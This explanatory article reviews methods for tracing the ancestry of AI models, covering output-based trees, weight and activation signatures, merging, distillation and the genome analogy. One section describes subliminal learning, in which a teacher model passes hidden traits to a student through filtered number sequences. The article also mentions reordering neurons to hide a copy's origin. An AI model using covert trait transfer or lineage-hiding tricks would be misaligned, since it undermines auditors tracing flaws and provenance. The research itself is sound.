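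When Yax and colleagues used fragments of computer code instead, the branching was again correct but the root was at the wrong ancestor. Neighbor-joining finds only how the lines join. Identifying the oldest point requires other information, so the researchers drew their larger trees without roots.

Those trees covered 111 open models and 45 closed ones. Neighbor-joining draws Mistral-7B at the tip of a branch, like any of its descendants, even though it is their ancestor. Biologists rarely have this problem because the common ancestors of living species are extinct. With perfectly additive distances, an ancestor would still be recognizable because its branch would have zero length. For example, if a parent is 1 from each of two children and the children are 2 apart, the parent's branch has length (1 + 1 − 2)/2 = 0. If the children are only 1.41 apart, the branch has length 0.29, and the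 parent looks like a third sibling that has changed less than the others.

Most of the families formed clear clusters. But OPT, Pythia, some Falcon models and the older GPT-3 models were mixed together, although the developers of OPT, Pythia and Falcon had each trained their base models from scratch. Yax and colleagues attribute this to similar training text, taken from a public archive of web pages. The distance they measured between models also predicted models' scores on standard tests, with an average correlation of 0.68 for families left out of the fitting, so it partly measures ability. Unrelated models with similar ability and training text may therefore end up on neighbouring branches.

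### LLM DNA

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, tried to give the genetic analogy a formal basis. They treat a language model as a function *f* that assigns a score to every possible output for every possible input up to some length. The distance $d_H$ between two models is the root of the average squared difference in their scores. A model's "DNA" is a short vector τ such that, for fixed positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ and any two models,

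$$c_1\,d_H(f_1,f_2)\;\le\;\lVert\tau_1-\tau_2\rVert\;\le\;c_2\,d_H(f_1,f_2).$$

Models that behave similarly have similar vectors, and vice versa. For a finite collection of models, such vectors exist by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection to a few dimensions roughly preserves the distances between points. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points.

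To extract the vector, the pipeline gives the model 600 prompts, 100 from each of six public datasets. A separate embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The pipeline joins the 600 lists end to end and multiplies the result by a fixed random matrix, which reduces it to 128 numbers. This method departs somewhat from the definition because it compares the meanings of sampled answers rather than the scores of all possible outputs.

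In one study, researchers extracted vectors from 305 models by 153 organizations. To test whether the vectors reveal relationships, they took 83 pairs that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs, which they treated as unrelated. A classifier trained on most of these pairs labelled 92% of the rest correctly, or 93% with a different embedding model. Accuracy was 74% using PhyloLM's distances and 59% when models were labelled related if they came from the same organization.

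Random pairs are an easy comparison because most differ in family, size and date. *LLM DNA* also reports a harder test that used only models with the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen family, where accuracy was between 83% and 87%. Random guessing had a precision of 68%, which suggests that about two thirds of these pairs were related, so calling every pair related would have been right about that often.

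The paper attributes many of the false positives to gaps in Hugging Face's records, and lists some of them as undocumented relationships. The gaps are real, but one of the listed pairs is Falcon-7b-instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which have different developers and architectures. Another is a small fine-tuned Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3. Shared weights are very unlikely to explain either match. Similar training text is a more plausible explanation, and if it is correct, these pairs are ordinary false positives.

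### Is "inheritance" the same as descent?

*LLM DNA* proves that its vectors have a property it calls inheritance, meaning that a model's descendants have vectors similar to its own. The proof uses the right-hand inequality above. If two models' behaviour differs by less than ε/$c_2$, their vectors are less than ε apart, which mathematicians would call continuity.

The theorem's only link to descent is its definition of evolution as any change that moves a model's behaviour by less than some threshold. By that definition, an independently trained model that behaves like Llama has evolved from Llama. Distance is also the same in both directions, so if a child has evolved from its parent, the parent has evolved from the child. A real child whose behaviour changed a lot during training would not count as a descendant. The theorem shows that small changes in behaviour cause small changes in the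 vector, which is a desirable property in a summary of behaviour, but it doesn't connect the vector to shared weights.

The fine-tuning experiment in the same paper shows that the distance only loosely follows a model's history. Training Llama3-8B-Instruct on ten mathematics examples moved its vector by 0.69, and training it on 10,000 moved it by only 0.80. If distances added up along a branch, a thousand times more data should have made a much larger difference. Some of the 0.69 may not come from training, because text generation is partly random and even two runs of one model would give somewhat different vectors.

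The paper uses neighbor-joining to build a tree that groups models of the same family together and places them in rough chronological order, with older designs such as Google's Flan-T5 near the root and recent Qwen and Gemma models further out. Llama and Qwen did not inherit weights from Flan-T5, so the tree shows a history of designs and behaviour. Any measure that tracks release date could produce a similar order.

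The position of the root is also doubtful. The paper places it at the midpoint of the longest path in the tree, which is reasonable only if models on both sides have changed at about the same rate. But the paper concludes from its branch lengths that Qwen and Gemma have evolved faster than Llama. In the four-model example, the longest path runs from B to D, and its midpoint falls between the two pairs, as it should. If D's branch were 8 long instead of 4, the midpoint would fall on that branch, and D would appear to have split off first, leaving C grouped with A and B.

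### Trees built from weights and activations

Yu and Wang tested whether ancestry can be traced over several generations. They fine-tuned seven pretrained image networks on three datasets in succession, producing a new generation each time. They then tried to identify which of the original seven each descendant came from. They knew the right answers because they had made all the descendants themselves. Random guessing would be correct about 14% of the time.

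| Method | Parent found | Grandparent found | Great-grandparent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 76% | 44% | 38% |
| Average absolute difference | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Average absolute difference, after predicting the fine-tuning | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Trained detector | 99% | 99% | 98% |

The plain difference between the networks' responses did much better than CKA. Yu and Wang suggest that measures such as CKA filter out differences that a rotation could remove, and that those differences are often the clues to lineage. In another experiment, with small networks and 20 candidate parents, CKA found the parent 4% of the time, slightly less often than chance.

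The third method uses the change in weights to predict what a child should do. If $\theta_p$ and $\theta_c$ are the weights of the candidate and the child, the prediction for input *x* is

$$\bar f_p(x) = f_p(x) + \nabla_\theta f_p(x)\,(\theta_c-\theta_p).$$

The second term estimates how the candidate's output would change if its weights moved to the child's. For the true parent, the prediction should be close to the child's actual output. For an unrelated candidate, the difference in weights didn't come from training that candidate, so adding the term improves the prediction little or makes it worse.

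The detector is a neural network that learns from examples of parents and children, using both their weights and their activations. Its results are excellent in most tests, but before the basic tests it had learned from other children of the same candidate parents, so those tests don't show how well it would do on a new family. For networks that divide images into regions, it found the right parent only 38% of the time.

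Horwitz and colleagues tried to recover whole trees of models from their weights alone, without training examples or a list of possible parents. They placed models at the branching points as well as the tips, so a tree could include ancestors that still exist alongside their descendants.

They first group models by the distance between their weights, which separates families with different base models. Within a family, they have to decide which way each link points. Distance can't help with this, so they use the kurtosis of the weights, a measure of how many extreme values there are:

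$$k = \sum_{\text{layers}} \frac{\text{mean of }(w-\mu)^4}{\big(\text{mean of }(w-\mu)^2\big)^2}.$$

They found that kurtosis rises during general pretraining and falls during specialized fine-tuning. So when one fine-tuned model descends from another, the parent should be the one with higher kurtosis. An algorithm then assigns one parent to every model except the root. It chooses the links that minimize the total distance plus a penalty for each link that violates the kurtosis rule.

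Their main test collections each had 105 image models in five trees, all with the same architecture. They had fine-tuned the models themselves, so the history was again certain. A link counted as correct only if it joined the right models in the right direction.

| How the models were fine-tuned | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Low-rank updates, ranks varied | 100% |
| Low-rank updates, all the same rank | 96% |
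| All weights | 94% |
| Mixed low-rank updates and full fine-tuning | 83% |
| Guessing | about 5% |

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds to each matrix a correction built from a few patterns. The number of patterns is the correction's rank. If two siblings have corrections of rank 8 and 16, the difference between them normally has rank 24. The rank of the difference between two models is therefore a distance that adds along branches, and Horwitz and colleagues used it for the LoRA models. When they used the ordinary distance instead, accuracy on the first collection fell from 100% to 78%.

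On a deeper tree of 121 models in five generations, the method got 79% of the links right. On five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, with the published documentation taken as the truth, it got one link wrong, making version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling.

The method relies heavily on outside knowledge, as that last test shows. The later versions of Stable Diffusion came from further general training, so Horwitz and colleagues had to reverse the kurtosis rule. Somebody who didn't know this would have drawn the arrows backwards. In the large tests, they also told the algorithm how many families there were. Nobody in these tests was trying to hide a model's origin. Someone who wanted to could reorder a copy's neurons, which would greatly increase its distance from its parent.

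### Models with several parents

A tree gives each model one parent, but a merged model has at least two. Suppose models P and Q are a distance of 2 apart, and somebody averages them to make M, which is 1 from each. The calculation used above for a living ancestor gives M a branch of length zero. Neighbor-joining would therefore place M, the child of P and Q, where it should place their common ancestor.

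A merged model's weights can contain enough information to identify both of its parents. In a preliminary experiment, Horwitz and colleagues took three unrelated image models (one trained on ImageNet labels, the others known as DINO and MAE), averaged the weights of each pair, and fine-tuned the results. They then compared each merged model with the average weights of several fine-tuned children of each possible parent. In every case, the merged model was clearly more similar to the averages for its two parents than to the average for the third model. The merger of the ImageNet model and DINO had cosine similarities of 0.976 and 0.192 with the averages for its parents and −0.001 with the average for MAE.

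Those two cosines are very unequal for a half-and-half merger. The likely reason is that the models' weights differ in size. If two parents have perpendicular weight vectors of lengths *a* and *b*, their average has a cosine of

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

with the first. A ratio of 0.976 to 0.192 means that the ImageNet model's vector is about five times as long as DINO's. The cosine can therefore identify the parents but doesn't reveal how much each contributed to the recipe. A method that could name only one parent would choose the ImageNet model and miss DINO.

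Developers more often merge models that descend from the same base, since the neurons of independently trained models don't correspond to each other. The candidates then have similar weights, which probably makes the problem harder than the one in the experiment.

Other models take their parts from different parents. Naver Cloud's entry in the Korean contest, for example, had an image component from Qwen. Yu and Wang built a more extreme case by stacking layers from several vision models and fine-tuning the result. Their detector identified the source of every layer, though for one layer it gave the correct source a probability of only 37%. A single tree can't represent such a model, because each layer has its own line of descent.

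Distillation raises a different difficulty, because a model can learn from one that isn't its parent. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has released models that started from Qwen's weights and were trained on text written by its own model, R1. By the definition used here, their parent is Qwen, but much of what makes them useful came from R1. *LLM DNA* found that these models lie near the Qwen3 cluster and treats this as evidence of inheritance. But its 305 models don't include R1, which is far larger than any of them, so the study can't show whether the distilled models are closer to Qwen or to R1.

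Yu and Wang tested a similar situation. While fine-tuning the children, they also pushed the children's outputs towards those of a teacher that was not the parent. The detector still found the parent 99% of the time. CKA found it 44% of the time, down from 68% in a comparable experiment without the teacher. Learning from the teacher evidently disturbed the children's representations much more than it obscured the origin of their weights.

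### Traits that pass through training text

Learning from another model's text can transfer more than the text appears to contain. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría describe and repeat it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, for example, and have it continue random sequences of numbers. They remove everything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tune a student on 10,000 of these sequences. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never receives the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it may name owls much more often than a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

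Cloud and colleagues did not find this between models with different starting weights, and they had a mathematical reason to expect that. In a simplified form, suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher's weights have since moved by a small amount Δ. The gap between their outputs on some input is about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A small training step that narrows the gap moves the student in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. The inner product of this movement with the teacher's own is

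$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from other weights, the gap no longer has this form and the argument fails.

This made subliminal learning look like a possible test of lineage. If a trait could pass through numbers only between related models, a successful transfer would show that two models were related.

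Later experiments don't support such a strict rule. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small Pythia and OLMo models that differ in known ways. They trained many students with different settings and counted those that named the animal with a higher probability than any control student.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
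|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
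| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was far stronger within one model than between models, but the count was well above chance in every row. Sharing the starting weights helped a good deal in Pythia, while in OLMo, sharing the training text helped more.

Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang, Anand and Paulo drew new numbers at random, preserving only these frequencies. The resulting sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A student doesn't need the teacher's exact weights to learn these frequencies, but it's less clear why learning them should give it a preference for an animal.

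The effect also often fails between models that do share weights. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed it in Qwen2.5-7B. A student whose teacher was told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Even in Qwen, students whose teachers were told to love elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did.

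In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the strength of subliminal learning depends on the LoRA rank, and that the effect disappears when all the weights are fine-tuned. It also depends on the wording of the prompt around the task. A Qwen student trained by a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when given the standard instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. Tang, Anand and Paulo did get transfer with full fine-tuning in a Pythia model about a fortieth of the size, so the title of Nief and Fu's paper is too strong as a general claim. Still, because the effect depends on such details, neither its presence nor its absence can serve as a test of ancestry.

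A family tree can leave out traits that a model picks up from another model's output. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that ordinary prose seems to carry traits between different architectures more readily than numbers do. It also reports that in chains of students, each trained on the output of the one before, a trait faded only slowly once it had reached the first student.

*LLM DNA* suggests that when auditors find a dangerous flaw in a model, they should check its descendants on the tree first. This makes sense for flaws inherited through the weights. But a flaw passed on through training text can reach a model that shares no weights with the model it came from, and a tree built from weights would put the two in separate families. To trace both kinds of flaw, auditors would need a diagram that records which models supplied a model's weights and which supplied its training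 text, and that allows several sources of each.

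## Why is the comparison with genomes hard to make precise?

Researchers who draw family trees of models often compare some part of a model with DNA, but no single part of a network has all the properties that let biologists trace ancestry through DNA. The strongest form of the comparison is that a model inherits an internal structure from its parent, that later training changes this structure only slightly, and that the structure identifies the model's family as reliably as DNA identifies an organism's. This is partly right, because a fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its parent, and the order of its neurons can reveal its descent even after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training.

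### Where population genetics already works

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, makes the most ambitious case for the analogy by applying the mathematics of population genetics to models that learn from each other's output. Suppose a model's knowledge is a list of items, each with some probability of appearing in its output. A child sees *n* samples of its parent's output and reproduces the frequencies it saw. This is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard description of how chance alone changes a small population. If *H* is the probability that two random samples differ, then after *t* generations

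$$E[H_t] = H_0\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t.$$

With 200 samples per generation, about 61% of the diversity is left after 100 generations. Adding *m* real examples to each generation stops the decline. As long as they are a small minority, about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of the original diversity survives, however large the rest of the training set is. One real example per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity, and ten keep 95%. Conservation biologists use a similar rule of thumb of one migrant per generation.

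Unlike most uses of genetic vocabulary, this one yields predictions, though trained networks depart from them somewhat. The networks that generated sequences lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts, and one that generated images lost it faster.

But the theory describes which knowledge survives in a line of models, not how to recognise the line's members. In the theory, a child inherits text from its parent and need not share any of its weights. Two separate lines that received real examples from the same source would also keep much the same knowledge.

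Gilestro's merging experiments raise a similar problem. Two networks trained on the same task from different random weights could be averaged almost without loss once their neurons were matched, but two networks taught conflicting labels could not. Gilestro concludes that the unit of inheritance is a "convention", a way of answering a class of questions, such as with "yes/no" or "1/2". Conventions may be the right unit for predicting whether a merger will work, but they would be a poor marker of descent because unrelated developers can easily choose the same one.

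### What DNA has that weights lack

DNA consists of discrete symbols, which makes the probability of a chance match easy to calculate. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* points out that each position in a protein has only 20 possibilities. If all 20 were equally common, two unrelated proteins would agree at about 5 positions in 100, and the chance of agreeing at 40 or more would be below 10⁻²⁴. *A tale of two ferredoxins* repeats a well-known argument that detectable similarity between sequences reflects common descent because there are so many possible sequences. Proteins with an unusually repetitive composition are exceptions because they have fewer possible sequences.

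It matters little that weights are continuous, because the cosine between two large independent weight matrices is also predictably close to zero. Representations are more like the repetitive proteins. The layers that Tang and colleagues studied have thousands of neurons but behave as if they had about 50, and unrelated models respond to the same inputs in similar ways.

A more serious difference is in how copies change. Even with a technique designed to cause mutations, Randall, Radford and colleagues (2016) changed only one to four letters of a gene per round in *An experimental phylogeny to benchmark ancestral sequence reconstruction*. Biologists can therefore look for rare changes that some species share and others lack. Copying a weight file causes no errors, but a single step of ordinary training can slightly change most of a model's billions of weights, so researchers usually have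 only an overall distance to compare instead of a short list of mutations.

DNA also has positions that correspond between relatives. If one species has gained a few letters, every later letter shifts, and alignment programs insert gaps to restore the match. Researchers can align the weights of related models in much the same way. But unrelated networks have no corresponding neurons. Anyone can also reorder a copy's neurons without changing its output, whereas no organism would survive an equivalent reordering of its genome.

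What an organism learns or does in its lifetime hardly affects the DNA sequence it passes on. A network's weights have no such separation between genotype and phenotype (observable traits). Training changes the weights in response to errors in the output, and a child model inherits the changed weights. Gilestro compares this to Lamarck's theory, rejected by biologists, that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired.

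The methods that biologists now use most for building trees rest on explicit probabilistic models of how sequences change, as *Performance assessment of phylogenetic inference tools using PhyloSmew* notes. In the simplest such model for DNA, each letter is equally likely to change into any of the other three. If two sequences differ at a share *p* of their positions, the expected number of changes per position since they separated is

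$$d = -\frac34\ln\left(1-\frac{4p}{3}\right).$$

When 30% of positions differ, *d* is about 0.38 rather than 0.30 because some positions have changed more than once. The formula turns an observed difference into a distance that can be added along the branches of a tree.

Training follows no comparable law. If a network's weights move 0.01 per step for 10,000 steps, they end up about 1 from the starting point when each step goes in a random direction, and 100 from it when all the steps go the same way. Developers also vary the step size. The distance between two models' weights therefore doesn't measure how much training separates them.

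### Changes that go in the same direction

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, treating each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. They found that models in one family tend to change in the same direction.

Laufer and colleagues found that siblings were more alike than parents and children. If mutations were random, siblings should be less alike, because two sets of changes separate them. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes three at random. Each child then shares seven traits with its parent, but two children share only about five with each other. The children in the study had tended to change in the same ways, for example by dropping languages other than English or adopting a more permissive licence.

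Metadata describe a model but are not part of the network, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that nothing they considered is a perfect analogy for DNA. Weights are part of the network, but they can change in parallel too. In Gilestro's experiments, models fine-tuned on the same prompts had similar weight changes. The cosine between those changes at first seemed to predict how badly merging two models would go, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation fell to 0.03 when Gilestro added pairs that shared prompts but had learned compatible answers, because the cosine had mostly been measuring shared training data.

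If two developers separately fine-tune the same base model on the same data, their models may be closer to each other than to other models fine-tuned from that base. An algorithm that builds a family tree from weights could then give the two models a recent common ancestor that never existed.

### Knowing the true tree

Networks have a clear advantage over organisms in that their true lineage is easier to establish. According to *Probabilistic Phylogenetic Inference with Insertions and Deletions*, biologists know true evolutionary trees from experiments only in a few unusual cases and infer the rest.

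Randall and colleagues created one of those cases from the gene for a red fluorescent protein. They produced a tree with 19 final sequences and 17 recorded branching points, separated by 833 mutations. They then used five methods to reconstruct the ancestors from the final sequences and the shape of the tree. All five got about 98% of the amino acids right. But in one lineage the protein had turned from red to green and quickly back to red, and every method wrongly reconstructed the green ancestor as red.

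Machine-learning researchers can produce such families far more easily and keep every ancestor on file. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes eight small language models trained from scratch on the same collection of children's stories, and descendants made from them by further training, pruning, quantization and merging in LoRA updates. CKA scored a related pair higher than an unrelated one about 86% of the time, while SVCCA did so 99% of the time. The original eight share their data and design, so they come close to the control that earlier tests of CKA lacked, a set of models that differ only in their seeds. SVCCA may have done better because descendants keep faint patterns that CKA gives little weight to.

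### Activations, outputs and training data as the genome

Activations fit the analogy even less well than weights, because they exist only in response to an input, and a different probe set can greatly change how similar two models look. They are more like a phenotype, such as a plant's height, which depends on the soil as well as the plant's genes. Phenotypes do carry information about descent, since biologists often classified species correctly by their visible traits long before they could read DNA. But phenotypes are also what unrelated species most often come to share.

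PhyloLM and *LLM DNA* treat a model's outputs as its genetic material. Text is discrete, like a DNA sequence, and outsiders can obtain it from closed models. But outputs are also part of the phenotype, and they can reflect shared training data as strongly as shared weights.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models the same 250 prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and used activations near the end of each network to list the 20 most likely next tokens. They measured the similarity of two models as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged over the prompts.

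| Relationship | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same developer, successive generations | 30 | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

The models with no common ancestor, all from the Pythia family, were more alike than the parents and children. This isn't a general rule, since the three children were DeepSeek models heavily fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and Qwen2.5-32B and its ordinary Instruct version scored 0.81. But a score of 0.45 could come from either kind of pair.

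Models trained on the same data came to resemble each other early in training. After 0.7% of their training, two Pythia models already had clearly similar lists, although the right answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts. Shared knowledge of the facts therefore can't explain the similarity. The models had probably picked up the same habits of wording.

Training data resemble a genome in that they are discrete and developers can copy them exactly. Pythia and RWKV resembled each other despite their different architectures, having learned from the same collection of text. But developers can train any number of models on one dataset without any of them descending from another, so sharing a dataset is more like sharing an upbringing than an ancestor. Datasets also have their own histories, which matter for copyright, but detecting a dataset does not identify whose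 weights a developer used.

### Likeness by descent and by convergence

Biologists call two features homologous if both come from the same feature in a common ancestor. In convergent evolution, similar features arise separately, usually because they solve the same problem. Theobald (2011), in *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure*, stresses that homology is a hypothesis about the cause of an observed similarity.

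Similarity and homology are easy to confuse because biologists often infer homology from similarity. *Many, but not all, lineage-specific genes can be explained by homology detection failure* describes the usual procedure. A search program such as BLAST scores the similarity of two sequences and reports an E-value, the number of sequences expected to score at least as high by chance. If the E-value is below a threshold such as 0.001, researchers treat the sequences as homologous. Theobald objects that a low E-value rules out only chance. Shuffling the inputs in a CKA test has the same limitation.

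A single similarity score can't show whether two models are alike because they share weights or because similar training made them converge. If two models score 0.8, shared weights might account for most of that, or similar training might account for all of it. Separating the two causes requires another measurement that convergence doesn't affect.

Toothed whales, which include dolphins, and two groups of bats independently evolved echolocation, the ability to navigate by echoes. *Parallel Evolution of Auditory Genes for Echolocation in Bats and Toothed Whales* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2012) examined three genes involved in hearing. Trees based on the amino acids in the proteins put echolocating animals together, in one case grouping dolphins with bats. In that gene, *Cdh23*, the same 21 amino-acid changes had evolved separately in the dolphin and one of the bat groups.

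Some changes in the DNA also leave the protein unaltered, because several three-letter codes stand for the same amino acid. Selection for better hearing can't favour these silent changes, so they are much less likely to converge. For *Cdh23*, a tree built from them nearly matched the accepted tree of the species.

The order of neurons is the closest thing a network has to these silent positions, since it has no effect on what the network computes. Zhu and colleagues' independence tests can therefore use it to distinguish shared descent from convergence, which CKA cannot do because it ignores the order. The analogy is limited, though, because silent changes accumulate over time and so help to show how long ago two species separated, whereas fine-tuning normally leaves the order of neurons unchanged. A match shows that two models are related but gives little indication of how closely.

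Biologists can also look at the pattern of similarities across many species. Descent with branching produces groups within groups, and Theobald argues that this pattern, more than similarity itself, is the evidence that all life has a common origin. Koonin and Wolf had objected to an earlier version of the argument, saying that any sufficiently similar sequences would give the same result. Theobald answered with four artificial sequences that were far more similar than expected by chance, with E-values of 10⁻¹⁷ or lower. Their similarities did not fit one tree, and separate origins scored better in the statistical test.

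This test would be difficult to apply to networks because it compares how probable the data are under different histories, which requires a model of mutation. Nested groups can also arise without inherited weights, since developers revise their own recipes and borrow from each other's.

### A proposal to measure architectural lineage

In *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article in F1000Research, Kist applies the same biological terms to network design. Architectures with a common design heritage, such as the image networks ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, count as homologous. Convolutional networks and vision Transformers count as convergent because they do the same task with different designs.

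To measure structural similarity, Kist suggests writing each network as a sequence of layers and aligning the sequences with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use for DNA and proteins. For example, "convolution, convolution, pooling, output" and "convolution, pooling, output" match once a gap is added to the second sequence. The algorithm adds a penalty for each gap or mismatch. Kist acknowledges that the algorithm can't properly handle branches or connections that skip layers, both of which are common in modern networks.

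The article then proposes an overall score:

$$S_{\text{total}} = \alpha S_{\text{structural}} + \beta S_{\text{functional}} + \gamma S_{\text{interaction}}.$$

The formula doesn't specify the weights α, β and γ or the interaction term. More importantly, adding the parts together can hide the distinction that the biological terms are meant to capture. Suppose all three weights are 1 and the interaction is the product of the other two terms. Two networks with the same design but different behaviour might have a structural similarity of 1 and a functional similarity of 0.4. Two networks with different designs but the same behaviour might have a structural similarity of 0.4 and a functional similarity of 1. Both pairs would score 1.8. Reporting the two similarities separately would be more useful.

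Even the structural score can't establish descent in the sense used here, because two ResNet-50s trained from different seeds have identical structures but share no weights. Kist's tree would show how designers borrowed and modified ideas, and researchers could check it against the papers where designers say what they built on. So far the tree is a proposal without experiments. Kist calls the analogy conceptual rather than literal and notes that no universal ground truth exists for checking such measures. Both published reviewers approved the article with reservations.

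### An outside standard for distance

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) shows what a good standard makes possible. The study tested whether Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA sequences, represents related bacteria in similar ways, so it concerns relatedness between bacteria rather than between models.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, took evolutionary distances for more than 2,400 species from a public database, which calculates them from mutations in 120 marker genes. Similar DNA would produce similar activations in almost any model, so Goodfire averaged each species' activations over randomly sampled stretches of its genome instead of comparing the same genes across species.

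The researchers then looked for a few directions in the activations along which similarity matched evolutionary distance. With ten directions, the correlation was 0.98 on the species used to find the directions and about 0.9 on whole branches of the tree that the researchers had held back.

This doesn't show that Evo 2 has reconstructed evolution, because the model may recognise related species by the frequencies of short DNA sequences. The frequencies of sequences up to four letters long predicted the species' positions along these directions with a correlation of about 0.9. But because the distances came from outside the model, Goodfire could measure how well they matched and see where they didn't, mainly for an unusual order of bacteria without cell walls.

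Studies of model lineage rarely have an independent measure of distance. *LLM DNA* takes its branch lengths from the same outputs it uses to build its tree, so there is nothing to check them against. Release dates are a poor substitute because unrelated models of the same age resemble each other. For families with public checkpoints, the amount of training between two models could serve as an outside measure, though it would need to account for the data and the size of the training steps.

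### What a precise claim has to state

The claim "This model shares its parent's DNA" is too vague to test unless it specifies what was inherited, such as the order of the neurons, the weights or the geometry of one layer's representations on a fixed probe set. Two models can be similar in one of these respects and differ in another.

A precise comparison also has to specify which changes a signature should survive, because calling it "robust" means little otherwise. The order of neurons survives fine-tuning but not deliberate shuffling. Similarity measured by CKA survives shuffling, but adding idle neurons can destroy it.

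The null baseline should come from models that share as much as possible except ancestry. For example, *Training Leaves Traces* uses a signature based on weights to compare Llama-2-7b with seven independently trained models of identical architecture. All seven scored within 0.00005 of zero, while three documented descendants scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336. The score of 0.336 is thousands of times higher than any of the unrelated scores, although it would look like a failure on a scale from 0 to 1.

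Finally, the claim needs error rates for a stated threshold and a stated population of models. A comparison with seven unrelated models can't show whether false matches occur once in a hundred comparisons or once in a million. The false positive rate of Zhu and colleagues' test of neuron order is known in advance, as long as the test's assumptions about training hold.
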